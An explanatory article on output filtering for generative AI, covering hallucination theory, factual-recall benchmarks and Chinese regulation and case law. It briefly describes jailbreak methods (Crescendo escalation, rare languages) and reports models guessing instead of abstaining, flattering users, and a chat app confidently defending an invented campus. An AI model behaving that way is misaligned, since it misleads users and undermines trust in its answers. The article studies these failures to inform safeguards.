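# Output filtering and review of generative AI, and the regulation that drives it

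## Why the output of a generative model needs a separate check

Output filtering software checks what a generative AI model produces, before the user sees it or while it is still appearing, and can block, replace, correct or label it. A generative model is a program that produces new text, images, audio or video in response to a request, called a prompt. Providers, the companies that offer these models to the public, train them to be accurate and to refuse forbidden requests. Training makes accuracy and refusal more likely but doesn't guarantee them, so providers add a separate check. Regulators and courts increasingly expect this check, and China requires it in detailed rules that it enforces.

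### How a language model writes an answer

A chat service runs on a large language model, a neural network that has learned statistical patterns from an enormous body of text. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the prompt and whatever text it has produced so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Li, Sun and colleagues, in *Survey of Hallucination Detection Methods for Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole answer $x$ of $T$ tokens, given a prompt $p$, as a product of these steps:

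$$P(x \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, p)$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. The formula has no term for whether the answer is true or whether the provider allows it.

*The Price of Intelligence*, by Russinovich, Salem and colleagues, reports that few applications always take the most probable token, because developers want varied text. Most applications instead draw the next token at random, weighted by probability, usually from a shortlist. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group whose probabilities reach a chosen total. The temperature setting raises or lowers the chance of drawing unlikely tokens. If a model gives "Canberra" a 90% probability and "Sydney" 8% after the words "The capital of Australia is", about one run in twelve will wrongly name Sydney, even with the same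 question and model.

Turning the randomness down helps less than one might expect. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions barely changed as the temperature rose from 0 to 1, then fell to zero at higher temperatures. Even without randomness, a model's answer can depend on how a question is worded. Russinovich and colleagues point out that a model may recall a fact for 99% of the plausible ways of asking and miss it for the rest. Early tokens also constrain later ones. If the answer to "Is the sky blue?" begins with "No", the most probable continuation may be an elaborate false explanation of why it isn't.

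*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of the time, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors. The prompt told the model to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

### False statements and forbidden statements

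Those three dates are hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. Li and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a model names Leonardo DiCaprio as the star of *Forrest Gump* instead of Tom Hanks.

Uncontrollability is the provider's inability to predict or guarantee a model's response to a given input. It causes harm when the response breaks a rule the provider meant to enforce. Russinovich and colleagues describe a customer-service model that receives an internal price list, a customer's purchase history and an email, and must draft a reply offering a discount. The model might include the whole price list in the reply. Every price would be correct, but the company would have leaked confidential information.

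An answer can be both false and forbidden. The statement that insulin treats severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar) is false, because insulin lowers blood sugar, and a provider that bans dangerous medical advice also forbids it. Other outputs are only one or the other. The price list is true but forbidden. A short story is full of false sentences that the user asked for, and no content policy bans a miscount, such as the "2" or "3" that DeepSeek-V3 gave in ten trials when Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK.

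For this reason, one filter cannot serve both purposes. A filter for forbidden content compares the text with a policy, so it would pass the claim about DiCaprio. A filter for falsehoods compares the text with evidence about the world and would pass the price list, because the figures are right. Readers learn little from a provider's report that "the filter works" unless the provider says which kind it means.

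Chinese writing on content safety tends to emphasise how uncontrollable model output is. Guo (2026), in *生成式人工智能的内容安全风险* (roughly, "The content security risks of generative AI"), argues that developers cannot ensure safe output even if they set strict rules for the input, because a model's output is probabilistic and its inner workings are hard to interpret. A court in Hangzhou has also recognised that providers have only limited control over what their models generate.

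### Why training leaves a remainder

Developers train a language model in two stages. Pretraining produces a base model that has learned to reproduce the distribution of a huge collection of text. Post-training then adjusts the base model towards useful, accurate and permissible answers, often with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Each stage leaves errors behind for different reasons.

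The argument about pretraining comes from Kalai and colleagues, three of whose four authors work at OpenAI. They start from a test that involves no writing. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the training distribution and half of them errors picked uniformly at random from all plausible errors, and sort the valid from the invalid. Any language model can sit this test: count a statement as valid if the model assigns it a probability above $1/E$, where $E$ is the number of plausible errors. The paper then proves that

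$$G \geq 2M - \frac{V}{E} - \delta$$

Here $G$ is the share of errors in what the model generates, $M$ is the share of statements it sorts wrongly, and $V$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their true share. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero because, if $\delta$ were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's training score, and training finds such improvements.

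Birthdays illustrate the bound. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so $V/E$ is tiny. If someone's birthday never appeared in the training text, the model cannot infer it from any pattern, and it separates true dates from false ones about as well as a coin toss. With $M$ near one half, the bound on generated errors approaches 100%.

Kalai and Vempala (2024) estimate the number of such facts from those that appear exactly once in the training data, and the 2025 paper extends their result to cover prompts and "I don't know" answers. They use Alan Turing's idea that the share of a sample made up of things seen only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next thing will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts small corrections, which come to roughly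 one percentage point with 364 wrong dates and a billion training examples, ignoring $\delta$.

The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors. Real data contain many, and nobody can remove them all from the trillions of tokens that models train on. Russinovich and colleagues note that nothing in the training process weights a source by its credibility, even if someone could work out the weights. Some errors are claims that were once true, or at least credible. A model trained on all the physics papers available at one point in the 1960s might have favoured the steady-state theory of the universe over the Big Bang, because few papers had yet reported the measurements that refuted it. Cleaning the data does help. Li and colleagues cite work by Filippova that markedly reduced hallucination by deleting training examples that contradicted the facts. But cleaning can't eliminate hallucination,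 because a model trained on a perfectly clean corpus would still get some facts wrong, such as people's birthdays.

Better models can avoid other errors. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spells the word DEEPSEEK letter by letter and counts the Ds correctly. But reasoning cannot recover a date that the model never learned.

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so even a blind guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". They examined ten popular benchmarks (standard tests), and nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but "I don't know" might still score lower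 than a fairly good answer that contains a hallucination. Developers who tune their models to do well on these tests therefore reward guessing, even if they don't intend to.

The paper proposes announcing the penalty for errors by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, with one point for a right answer, zero for "I don't know" and minus nine for a wrong one. A model with probability $q$ of being right then expects $q - 9(1-q)$ points from answering, which is positive only when $q$ exceeds 0.9. The paper recommends building this scoring into the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence while leaderboards reward guessing. Human ratings also distort the incentive. Li and colleagues describe models that flatter users at the expense of the truth after training on human feedback, possibly because the scoring put too much weight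 on user satisfaction.

Post-training teaches a model to refuse requests for forbidden content. Unlike a block imposed by a filter, the model generates this refusal itself, as it does any other text, and so produces it only with some probability. Russinovich and colleagues add that post-training covers only a limited range of situations. The model also learned language from text that contained objectionable material, and a user's messages or the model's own earlier answers can move a conversation outside the range where refusals hold. In the Crescendo attack, a user starts with harmless requests and escalates in small steps, each building on the last answer. Other attacks use languages that are rare in the training data. Russinovich and colleagues base their argument on how models work and give no failure rate for refusals, but even a small rate matters, since a model that refused a forbidden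 request 999 times in 1,000 would still comply a thousand times in a million attempts.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

In 2024, Xu and colleagues proved a version of a stronger claim, that no language model can ever be free of hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises the proof as defining hallucination as any inconsistency between a computable model and a computable function that gives the true answer, and showing that every language model has such inconsistencies on at least one input.

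Kalai and colleagues disagree, arguing that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. As a counterexample, they describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

The two results are compatible because they treat abstentions differently. The impossibility proof counts "I don't know" as an inconsistency because it is not the true answer, whereas Kalai and colleagues count it as valid. Their definition is more useful to someone who has to rely on the answer, since an abstention misleads nobody. However, a database with a calculator makes a poor chat service. The inequality above implies that a model that makes no errors must be badly calibrated, and so must have moved away from the pretraining objective. Kalai and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that,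 for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or lose part of the range of valid output. A model can make fewer errors by abstaining, but it then leaves more questions unanswered. Calling errors "inevitable" is therefore too strong for a model that may decline to answer, but about right for a general-purpose service that attempts nearly every question.

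Web search gives the model many of the facts it lacks, but when a search finds nothing conclusive, the same scoring still rewards a guess.

### How often current models guess

The firm Artificial Analysis measures this trade-off directly with a test of factual recall, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. Correct answers raise the net score, which runs from -100 to 100, incorrect answers lower it, and abstentions do neither. When the test appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they answered these deliberately hard questions correctly barely more often than incorrectly.

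The test also yields a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it did not know. It leaves out correct answers, so it is not the share of all answers that are false, as the name might suggest. A model that got 90 questions in 100 right and guessed wrongly on the other ten would have a rate of 100%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

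Models have become more knowledgeable without becoming better at declining questions they can't answer. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded its highest accuracy until then, 67.2%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. However, the model attempted an answer on 72.6% of the questions it did not get right, up from 63.6% for its predecessor, and this increase cancelled out the gain in accuracy in the net score.

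In October the firm removed the questions that had become too easy, so later figures cannot be compared directly with the earlier ones. On the new set, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. Those figures imply that it answered about 12 questions in 100 wrongly, out of the 21 it did not get right, which is a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in accuracy when it was released in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, and Gemini 4 Argon, at high effort, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%.

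The Gemini results are good evidence that a model can abstain, since large commercial models now do so most of the time. The small model's place in the table shows that a low rate of wrong guesses does not necessarily mean a model knows much. The most accurate model still guesses wrongly, instead of abstaining, on more than half of the questions it does not get right.

Users usually can't tell from the wording of a model's answer that it is a guess. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of models' wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedging was more common in wrong answers than in right ones (24.7% against 11.1%), and answers with a hedge were wrong 64.0% of the time, against 40.2% for those without. But as a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, the wording scored only 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some questions left out what they referred to, so a model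 had to assume something to answer them. Only 27 of 471 answers to such questions stated the assumption or mentioned the gap.

The model contains better signals of accuracy than its finished text does. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites findings that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and can evaluate their own answers. A checking system can use such signals, but they are not available to a reader who sees only the finished text.

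### The review layer and the premise behind it

The review layer is the full set of checks around a model, including the rules for acting on them. An input check reads the prompt and can stop a request before the model runs. An output filter examines what the model has generated. Human reviewers look at samples or at cases the software cannot settle. When a problem is detected, the rules determine whether the service blocks the answer, replaces it with a stock reply, corrects it or attaches a warning. Russinovich and colleagues recommend a similar combination, plus a test of whether several models agree.

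An input check can save the computation needed to generate an answer, but input checks alone are not enough. The requests in the price-list and birthday cases were both harmless, and the faults appeared only in the output.

Adding a filter makes sense only if it can succeed where the model failed. The usual reason to expect this is that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Factoring a large number can take years, but multiplying the factors to check the result takes a moment. Many checks on text are also easier than writing it. Li and colleagues describe a model that was given a document recommending weeks 24 to 30 of pregnancy as the best window for a three-dimensional ultrasound scan, but answered "weeks 20 to 32". Catching this error only requires comparing the two ranges. A filter can also read the finished answer as a whole, whereas the model had to choose each token before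 the rest of the answer existed.

Kalai and colleagues formalise this premise by proving that generating valid answers is at least as hard as judging them, since a model must in effect judge every candidate to generate a valid one. The theorem does not show that judging is easy. The judge in the proof is the generating model itself, so it has the same gaps in knowledge. Where facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, the model judges poorly too, and this raises its error rate. A second model that learned from similar text will be no better at recognising the right date. It may still detect that three attempts gave three different dates, which is the basis of several detection methods. But if the model repeats the same wrong date every time, this comparison cannot reveal the error, and the check needs a source outside the model.

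The premise also fails when the text does not contain the information needed to judge it. A filter with no record of which prices are confidential will treat a confidential price list as an ordinary one. If a user asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about mobile phones may be accurate but useless, and nothing in the prompt or the answer reveals the mismatch. How much a filter removes depends on how far its blind spots overlap with the model's, which has to be measured.

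Human reviewers can supply some of the missing context, and Russinovich and colleagues count expert review among the most reliable safeguards for critical uses. But they also note that reviewers tire when the volume is large, even experts miss subtle errors, and people defer to machines. In one study the article cites, participants in an emergency followed a robot's instructions although they had just watched it perform badly.

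## What Chinese law makes a provider answer for

Chinese law requires a provider to keep forbidden content from the public altogether, but for accuracy it requires only that the provider take effective measures. A court in Hangzhou has dismissed a claim over a hallucination largely on that basis.

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of online content, issued them with six other government bodies in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. The regulators had substantially revised an earlier draft after public comments (Duan, Cai and Jin, *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, 2023). The Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, but not companies or universities that use a model only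 in-house.

### The duties in the Interim Measures

Article 4 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) lists the prohibited content. In the translation in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, the list includes inciting subversion, separatism or the overthrow of the socialist system, endangering national security, harming the nation's image, advocating terrorism or extremism, promoting ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity, and "fake and harmful information". Services must also uphold the Core Socialist Values, an official set of political and moral principles, and must not infringe other people's reputation, privacy or image.

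The wording of Article 4 is less strict about other faults. Providers must take "effective measures" to prevent discrimination and to increase accuracy and reliability in ways suited to the type of service. Generating a single call to overthrow the government therefore breaks the text of the article, but generating a single wrong date does not if the provider has been working on accuracy.

Article 9 makes providers responsible "as the producers of online information content". A producer is more exposed to liability than a company that only hosts or transmits what users post. Under Articles 1195 to 1197 of the Civil Code, that company is liable for a user's infringement only if it knew or should have known about it, or failed to act after a complaint. This protection is called a safe harbour. Cheng Xiao (2026), a law professor at Tsinghua University, argues in an article on AI and the right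 to reputation that AI providers cannot use it, because they choose the training data, the labelling rules and the algorithm, which makes the output their own act. Xiong Qi, a law professor at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, disagrees on copyright and would keep AI platforms under the safe-harbour rules. He would still sometimes require a platform to change the model's parameters if a particular prompt reliably reproduces infringing content.

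Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly deal with it, for example by stopping generation, stopping transmission or removing it. These measures match the points at which an output filter can act: while the model is writing, before the answer reaches the user, or after the user has seen it. The provider must also correct the model, through further training or similar measures, and report to the authorities. If people use the service for illegal activities, the provider must warn them, limit what they can do or cut them off, keep the records and report the activity.

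An earlier regulation requires providers to check for illegal content rather than wait until they learn of it, as Article 14 alone would allow. In force since January 2023, it covers "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for media that AI has generated or altered, including text. Its Article 10, which Cheng cites among the provider's duties, requires providers to review both what users enter and what the service produces, by technical or human means. Providers must also maintain a library of features for recognising illegal and harmful information, with rules for adding entries, and keep logs. Of the rules Cheng lists, Article 10 comes closest to directly ordering input checks and an output filter.

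Other articles of the Interim Measures let outsiders check the provider's work. Article 15 requires the provider to offer an easy way to complain and to publish its procedures and time limits for handling complaints. Article 17 requires services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which roughly means those that could shape opinion or get people to act together, to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets numerical thresholds for the tests used in the assessment. During an inspection, the provider must explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms.

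Article 21 applies the penalties in existing laws such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can issue warnings, criticise the provider publicly or order corrections, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. If a service based abroad breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take technical measures against it.

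### From "true and accurate" to "effective measures"

The draft that the CAC published on 11 April 2023 was much harsher on false statements than the final text. The table compares the two, using the translation in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy.

| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final Measures |
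|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Must be "true and accurate" (Art. 4) | Effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability (Art. 4) |
| False information | Prohibited (Art. 4) | Prohibited where "fake and harmful" (Art. 4) |
| Accuracy of training data | Provider must be able to ensure it (Art. 7) | Effective measures to increase it (Art. 7) |
| After a violation comes to light | Filter it, and prevent a repeat within three months by retraining or similar methods (Art. 15) | Promptly stop or remove it, retrain or take similar measures, and report it; no deadline (Art. 14) |
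| Security assessment | All services to the public (Art. 6) | Services that could influence or mobilise the public (Art. 17) |
| Fines set by the rules themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | None (Art. 21) |

No general-purpose chat service could have met the draft's standard of accuracy. A provider that took it literally would have had to withhold every answer it could not verify, much like the system Kalai and colleagues describe, which consists of a database and a calculator. Under the final text, a provider does not have to verify every answer before release, and a filter for falsehoods is one way to show that it has taken effective measures.

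The draft also prohibited 虚假信息, "false information", while the final text prohibits 虚假有害信息, which adds the word "harmful". If information must be both false and harmful to be prohibited, the ban still covers a fabricated report of a bank collapse but not a wrong campus address. The Measures do not define the phrase, so providers have to decide for themselves when a false statement is harmful.

The retraining deadline would have been just as hard to meet. The draft's Article 15 applied to any output that broke the rules, including simple mistakes, because the rules required accuracy. Whenever a user reported one, the provider would have had three months to make sure the model did not repeat it, which retraining cannot guarantee. The final Article 14 covers only "illegal content" and sets no deadline. Providers still have to correct the model, but they can use a filter to block a known problem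 until the next round of training.

Article 14 is stricter than the draft because it requires a report to the authorities. It does not specify whether a provider must report an answer that its filter blocked before anyone saw it. This matters to a provider whose filter logs every detection, since those logs show what the provider has discovered.

### The invented campus

The Hangzhou Internet Court, one of three Chinese courts that specialise in online disputes, issued the country's first judgment on harm from an AI hallucination. The fullest account is *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), in the Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报.

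A man surnamed Liang registered with a general-purpose chat app in March 2025. On 29 June he asked it about applying to a college, and the answer described a campus that did not exist. When Liang corrected and rebuked the app, its reply repeated that the campus was real and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the information was wrong. He then pasted in admissions information from the college's website, and the next reply admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

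He did so on 25 July, according to a later report in 浙江法治报 (2026), which identifies the college as a vocational one in Yunnan. Liang claimed 9,999 yuan rather than the promised 100,000. He argued that the false information had misled him, made him miss the chance to apply and left him to pay for checking facts and pursuing the claim. The company replied that it had taken due care, that a model's output was not a legal commitment and that Liang had lost nothing.

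The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. The court announced on 29 December 2025 that the judgment had taken effect. The judgment was still unpublished in February 2026, according to an analysis by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026). Outsiders therefore know of the reasoning only through the court's notice, press reports and a judge's explanations.

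The court first held that the promise of 100,000 yuan was not binding. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot make a commitment of its own or act as the company's agent or messenger. The company had not used the model to set or convey an offer, and had never indicated that it would be bound by what the model generated. Social convention and business practice also gave Liang no good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise. This reasoning fits a general chat app well, but it might fit less well if a company used a chatbot to tell customers about its own prices or refunds, because it would then be using the model to convey its terms.

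### Fault or strict liability

The court then had to decide whether the company could be liable without having done anything wrong. Under China's product liability rules, a manufacturer can be liable for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. Judge Xiao, who heads the court's cross-border trade tribunal, acknowledges in 浙江法治报 that some people want this strict liability to apply to generative AI.

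There is a real case for strict liability. Users cannot see how a provider trained or tested its model, so they will struggle to prove carelessness. The provider earns money from the service and can spread the cost of errors across all its users, whereas a person who acts on a bad answer bears the whole loss. Strict liability would also give providers a reason to improve their checks beyond what their competitors do.

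The court preferred ordinary fault liability under Article 1165 of the Civil Code. It noted that the Interim Measures call generative AI a "service", and gave four reasons for not treating it as a product. A chat app has no specific purpose and no workable standard for inspecting its quality. Its output is not normally highly dangerous. Providers cannot sufficiently foresee or control that output. Strict liability could burden providers too heavily and hold back the industry. Judge Xiao adds that a traditional product has a fixed form and a known range of risks, while each AI output is a unique response to an open-ended request.

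The argument from lack of control is weaker than it looks, because strict product liability also covers defects that a careful manufacturer could not prevent. The lack of a quality standard is a better reason. There is no agreed limit on how often a general chat app may be wrong, so a court would find it hard to call a single wrong answer a defect. But an app that gives medical advice has a definite purpose, and its mistakes can injure people. The court recognised this to some extent. According to CTILS, it said that services in health care, psychological counselling and emotional companionship must meet higher technical requirements, though it kept them within fault liability.

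Zhu Xiaofeng (2026), a law professor at the Central University of Finance and Economics, proposes a middle course for false statements about people. Under this proposal, the law would presume fault when a provider, acting as a handler of personal information, infringes someone's rights. Ordinary fault liability would apply elsewhere. Where fault is presumed, the provider would have to show that it had been careful. The user would not have to prove carelessness, and the provider would not be liable for errors it could not have prevented.

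### Three duties of care

Under fault liability, the outcome depends on how much care a provider owes. The court described three duties, and said that their content would change as the technology developed:

- Providers must strictly review toxic, harmful and illegal information.
- They must warn users prominently that answers may be inaccurate. Where a professional question involves personal safety or property, the warning must be explicit and appear at the right moment.
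- They must use the technical measures customary in the industry to make answers more accurate.

The company had put notices on its welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. One told users, roughly, that the content was for reference only and that they should check it carefully. To improve accuracy, the company used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. It had also completed the required filings and assessments. The company showed the court several layers of safeguards, and the court found no fault.

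Liang would have lost even if the court had found fault. He gave no evidence that he had missed a chance to apply, and the court held that the false campus had not materially influenced his decision. So the court did not have to decide whether a careful provider is liable when a hallucination causes serious harm. CTILS calls this an open question, especially when the user is a child, an elderly person or someone who is mentally vulnerable. Lawyers who spoke to 浙江法治报 stressed that Liang had suffered no obvious loss and had used a general-purpose app, not a robot or a specialised industry service.

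According to CTILS, the court did not expect the company to check every answer for accuracy, because it considered this technically infeasible for an app that receives huge numbers of unpredictable questions on every subject. However, the third duty depends on industry custom. If most competitors begin to check answers against sources, a provider that does not will fall below the standard, even though the Measures have not changed. The duty to warn also requires more than a fixed notice at the bottom of the screen. To warn users at the right moment, the software has to recognise questions about someone's health or savings, which can be done with a classifier.

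### Duties of result and duties of means

Civil lawyers distinguish a duty of result, which a party breaches whenever the promised outcome does not occur, from a duty of means, which it breaches only if it does not make the required effort. In a 浙江法治报 comment on the case, Cheng Xiao uses this distinction to explain the judgment. He treats the duty concerning illegal content as a duty of result, so once the service generates prohibited information, it has broken the law and the provider is at fault. He treats the duty concerning accuracy as a duty of means, which a court must set by considering the state of the technology, the effect of the content and other factors.

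Suppose a service gives 10 million answers a day, and one in 10,000 contains something illegal. A filter that catches 99% of those 1,000 illegal answers lets ten through. Under a duty of result, the provider is at fault ten times a day, however good the filter is by industry standards. Under a duty of means, fault would depend on the quality of the filter and on whether a comparable company would have caught those ten.

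Cheng's own article from March 2026 makes the strict reading harder to sustain. In it, he lists the statutory duties of AI providers, including content review, and calls them duties of means because liability in tort rests on fault. He argues that a provider that has taken the steps the law requires has not broken its duty, even if false content still appears. The article concerns damage to reputation, so he may not have had political or obscene content in mind, but his reason applies to any civil claim based on fault. The court's phrase, a duty of "strict review", also describes an activity rather than an outcome. Article 14 supports this view too, since it sets out what to do with illegal content that has already appeared, which suggests the drafters expected some to appear.

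Filter designers are still safer assuming the strict reading where content is plainly illegal. Regulators do not need a plaintiff or proof of harm to order a correction or suspend a service, and Article 4 prohibits the content without mentioning the provider's efforts to prevent it. The less demanding reading matters more in a civil suit, where the provider can present its filter as evidence of care.

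Cheng also explains how courts should judge a provider's efforts to be accurate. A provider that breaches a specific legal duty is automatically negligent. If it has complied, or no specific duty exists, the court should ask whether the technology of the time could have prevented the error. When a model answers without web search, it relies on its own parameters, and the court should consider how hard hallucinations are to eliminate. When it uses web search, the provider resembles a publisher that repeats other people's reports and must make reasonable checks. A genuine, working link to a source is enough, even if the page itself turns out to be wrong, because nobody can verify the whole internet. But if the link is fake, or the quotation appears nowhere online, Cheng would find the provider negligent. Software can test whether a link works and whether a quoted sentence appears on the page,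 so this part of the accuracy duty is fairly easy to automate.

Damage to reputation is harder to filter because the same words can be lawful or unlawful. Cheng uses an example from American legal scholars, in which a user asks a model about a man called Brian Lee. If the user asks what crimes Lee has committed and the model invents a robbery, the answer is a false statement of fact. If the user asks for a story in which someone of that name commits a robbery, the answer is fiction. If the user asks for evidence that Lee committed a robbery on a particular evening, the answer could be either. A filter needs the prompt as well as the output to tell these cases apart.

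### The Ultraman cases

Two copyright cases about Ultraman, a Japanese science fiction hero, show what happens to providers that lack the safeguards Liang's opponent could cite.

The first defendant ran a website that generated images with another company's model. When asked for "Ultraman Dyna", it produced pictures that closely resembled the character. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court found that the website had infringed the rights to reproduce and adapt the work, according to Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* (2024). The court derived the duty of care from the Interim Measures and held that it included providing a channel for complaints, adequate warnings to users and conspicuous labels on AI output. It found the website at fault and awarded 10,000 yuan, including expenses, out of the 300,000 claimed.

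The court also ordered the website to prevent similar images through technical measures such as keyword filters. It rejected the defence that another company supplied the image service. But it refused to order the removal of Ultraman pictures from the training data, because the defendant had not trained the model. A company in this position cannot change how the model behaves, so it must comply mainly by controlling inputs and outputs.

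The second defendant let its users train and share LoRA models, small add-ons that teach an image generator to reproduce a particular subject. The Hangzhou Internet Court held it liable in September 2024 for contributing to its users' infringement, and a higher court upheld the judgment that December. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, several circumstances counted against the platform. The platform recommended Ultraman models on its home page and earned money from memberships and points. Its user agreement said it would not review what users uploaded, and the evidence did not clearly show a complaints channel in an obvious place. It blocked some of the content and began reviewing for intellectual property only after the lawsuit started, which convinced the court that it could have done so earlier. The court awarded 30,000 yuan and ordered the platform to delete the infringing images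 and models, but not users' other uploads.

This case differs from Liang's in how predictable the output was. Ordinary generated images vary at random, but a LoRA model trained on Ultraman reproduces the character consistently, so the platform should have foreseen the infringement. The company in Liang's case had no comparable way to know that its app would invent a campus. The Hangzhou copyright ruling, as Cheng quotes it, compares the provider with an ordinary company in the same business. A provider is not at fault if such a company would hardly have noticed the infringement, or if the provider took the measures that the technology of the time allowed. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, concludes from the Chinese cases that courts expect more of providers that have more control over the output and profit more from it.

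### Later rules on labels and companions

Rules in force since September 2025 require providers to label what their services generate. Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), of Han Kun Law Offices, explain that providers must add a visible or audible notice and embed a hidden label in the file's metadata, with details such as the provider's name or code and a number for the content. When platforms review an app for listing, they must check whether it can generate content and whether its labels are complete. Because everything a provider's model produces needs a label, the provider can comply with the labeling rules without judging whether the output is true or lawful.

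The rules on companion services require much more judgement. They apply to AI that simulates a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, such as a virtual friend or partner, but not to customer service, question-answering or work assistants. They took effect on 15 July 2026, as Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), Article 8 prohibits the familiar political and criminal categories of content, as well as output that encourages, glorifies or implies self-harm or suicide, verbal abuse that damages users' dignity or mental health, and attempts to draw out secrets or personal information. For minors, it also prohibits content that might lead them to copy unsafe behaviour or develop extreme emotions.

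Providers must have technical measures and staff for managing content that match the service's size, type and users. The rules also prohibit excessive flattery and encouraging emotional dependence. A filter that checks one answer at a time would miss much of this, because dependence can build over hundreds of affectionate replies that may each be harmless.

A provider must sometimes do more than block an answer. If a user shows extreme emotions, the service must generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If it detects a threat to life, such as an intention to commit suicide, the provider must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The provider therefore has to check the user's messages as well as the model's replies, and have people available to act on what it finds.

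Providers must assess a companion service before launch and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Regulators can fine providers 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious violations or refusal to make corrections, a penalty they had dropped from the 2023 Measures. The fine can reach 200,000 yuan if a violation endangers life or health and causes harm.

China does not yet have a general AI law to unify these rules. In March 2026 the head of the national legislature's standing committee promised more research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). The cabinet went further and put speeding up a comprehensive law on its 2026 agenda, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda*. In May the Supreme People's Court added rules for judging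 AI-related cases to its agenda, according to MLex's *China's justice ministry, top court step up AI legislative push* (2026). The court's rules could settle whether other courts must follow Hangzhou in requiring proof of fault.

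## The tests a service must pass in China

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national standard better known as GB/T 45654-2025, sets the pass marks for the security assessment under the Interim Measures. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and China's standards agency issued it in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. TC260, the national technical committee on cybersecurity standards, oversaw the drafting. About 40 organisations took part, including companies that have to pass the tests, such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

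In the main test, an assessor asks the model at least 1,000 risky questions, and at least 90% of the answers must contain none of 31 listed risks. Other tests check that the model refuses the questions it should and answers the rest. These scores cover only the model, and the standard sets none for the output filter between the model and the public.

### The 31 risks

An appendix sorts the risks into five groups and gives the minimum number of keywords and test questions a provider should prepare for each risk.

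| Group | Risks | Keywords per risk | Content questions per risk | Questions to refuse per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of the Core Socialist Values | 8 | 200 | 50 | 20 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or leaking trade secrets | 5 | None set | 20 | None set |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation | 7 | None set | 20 | None set |
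| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | None set | 20 | None set |

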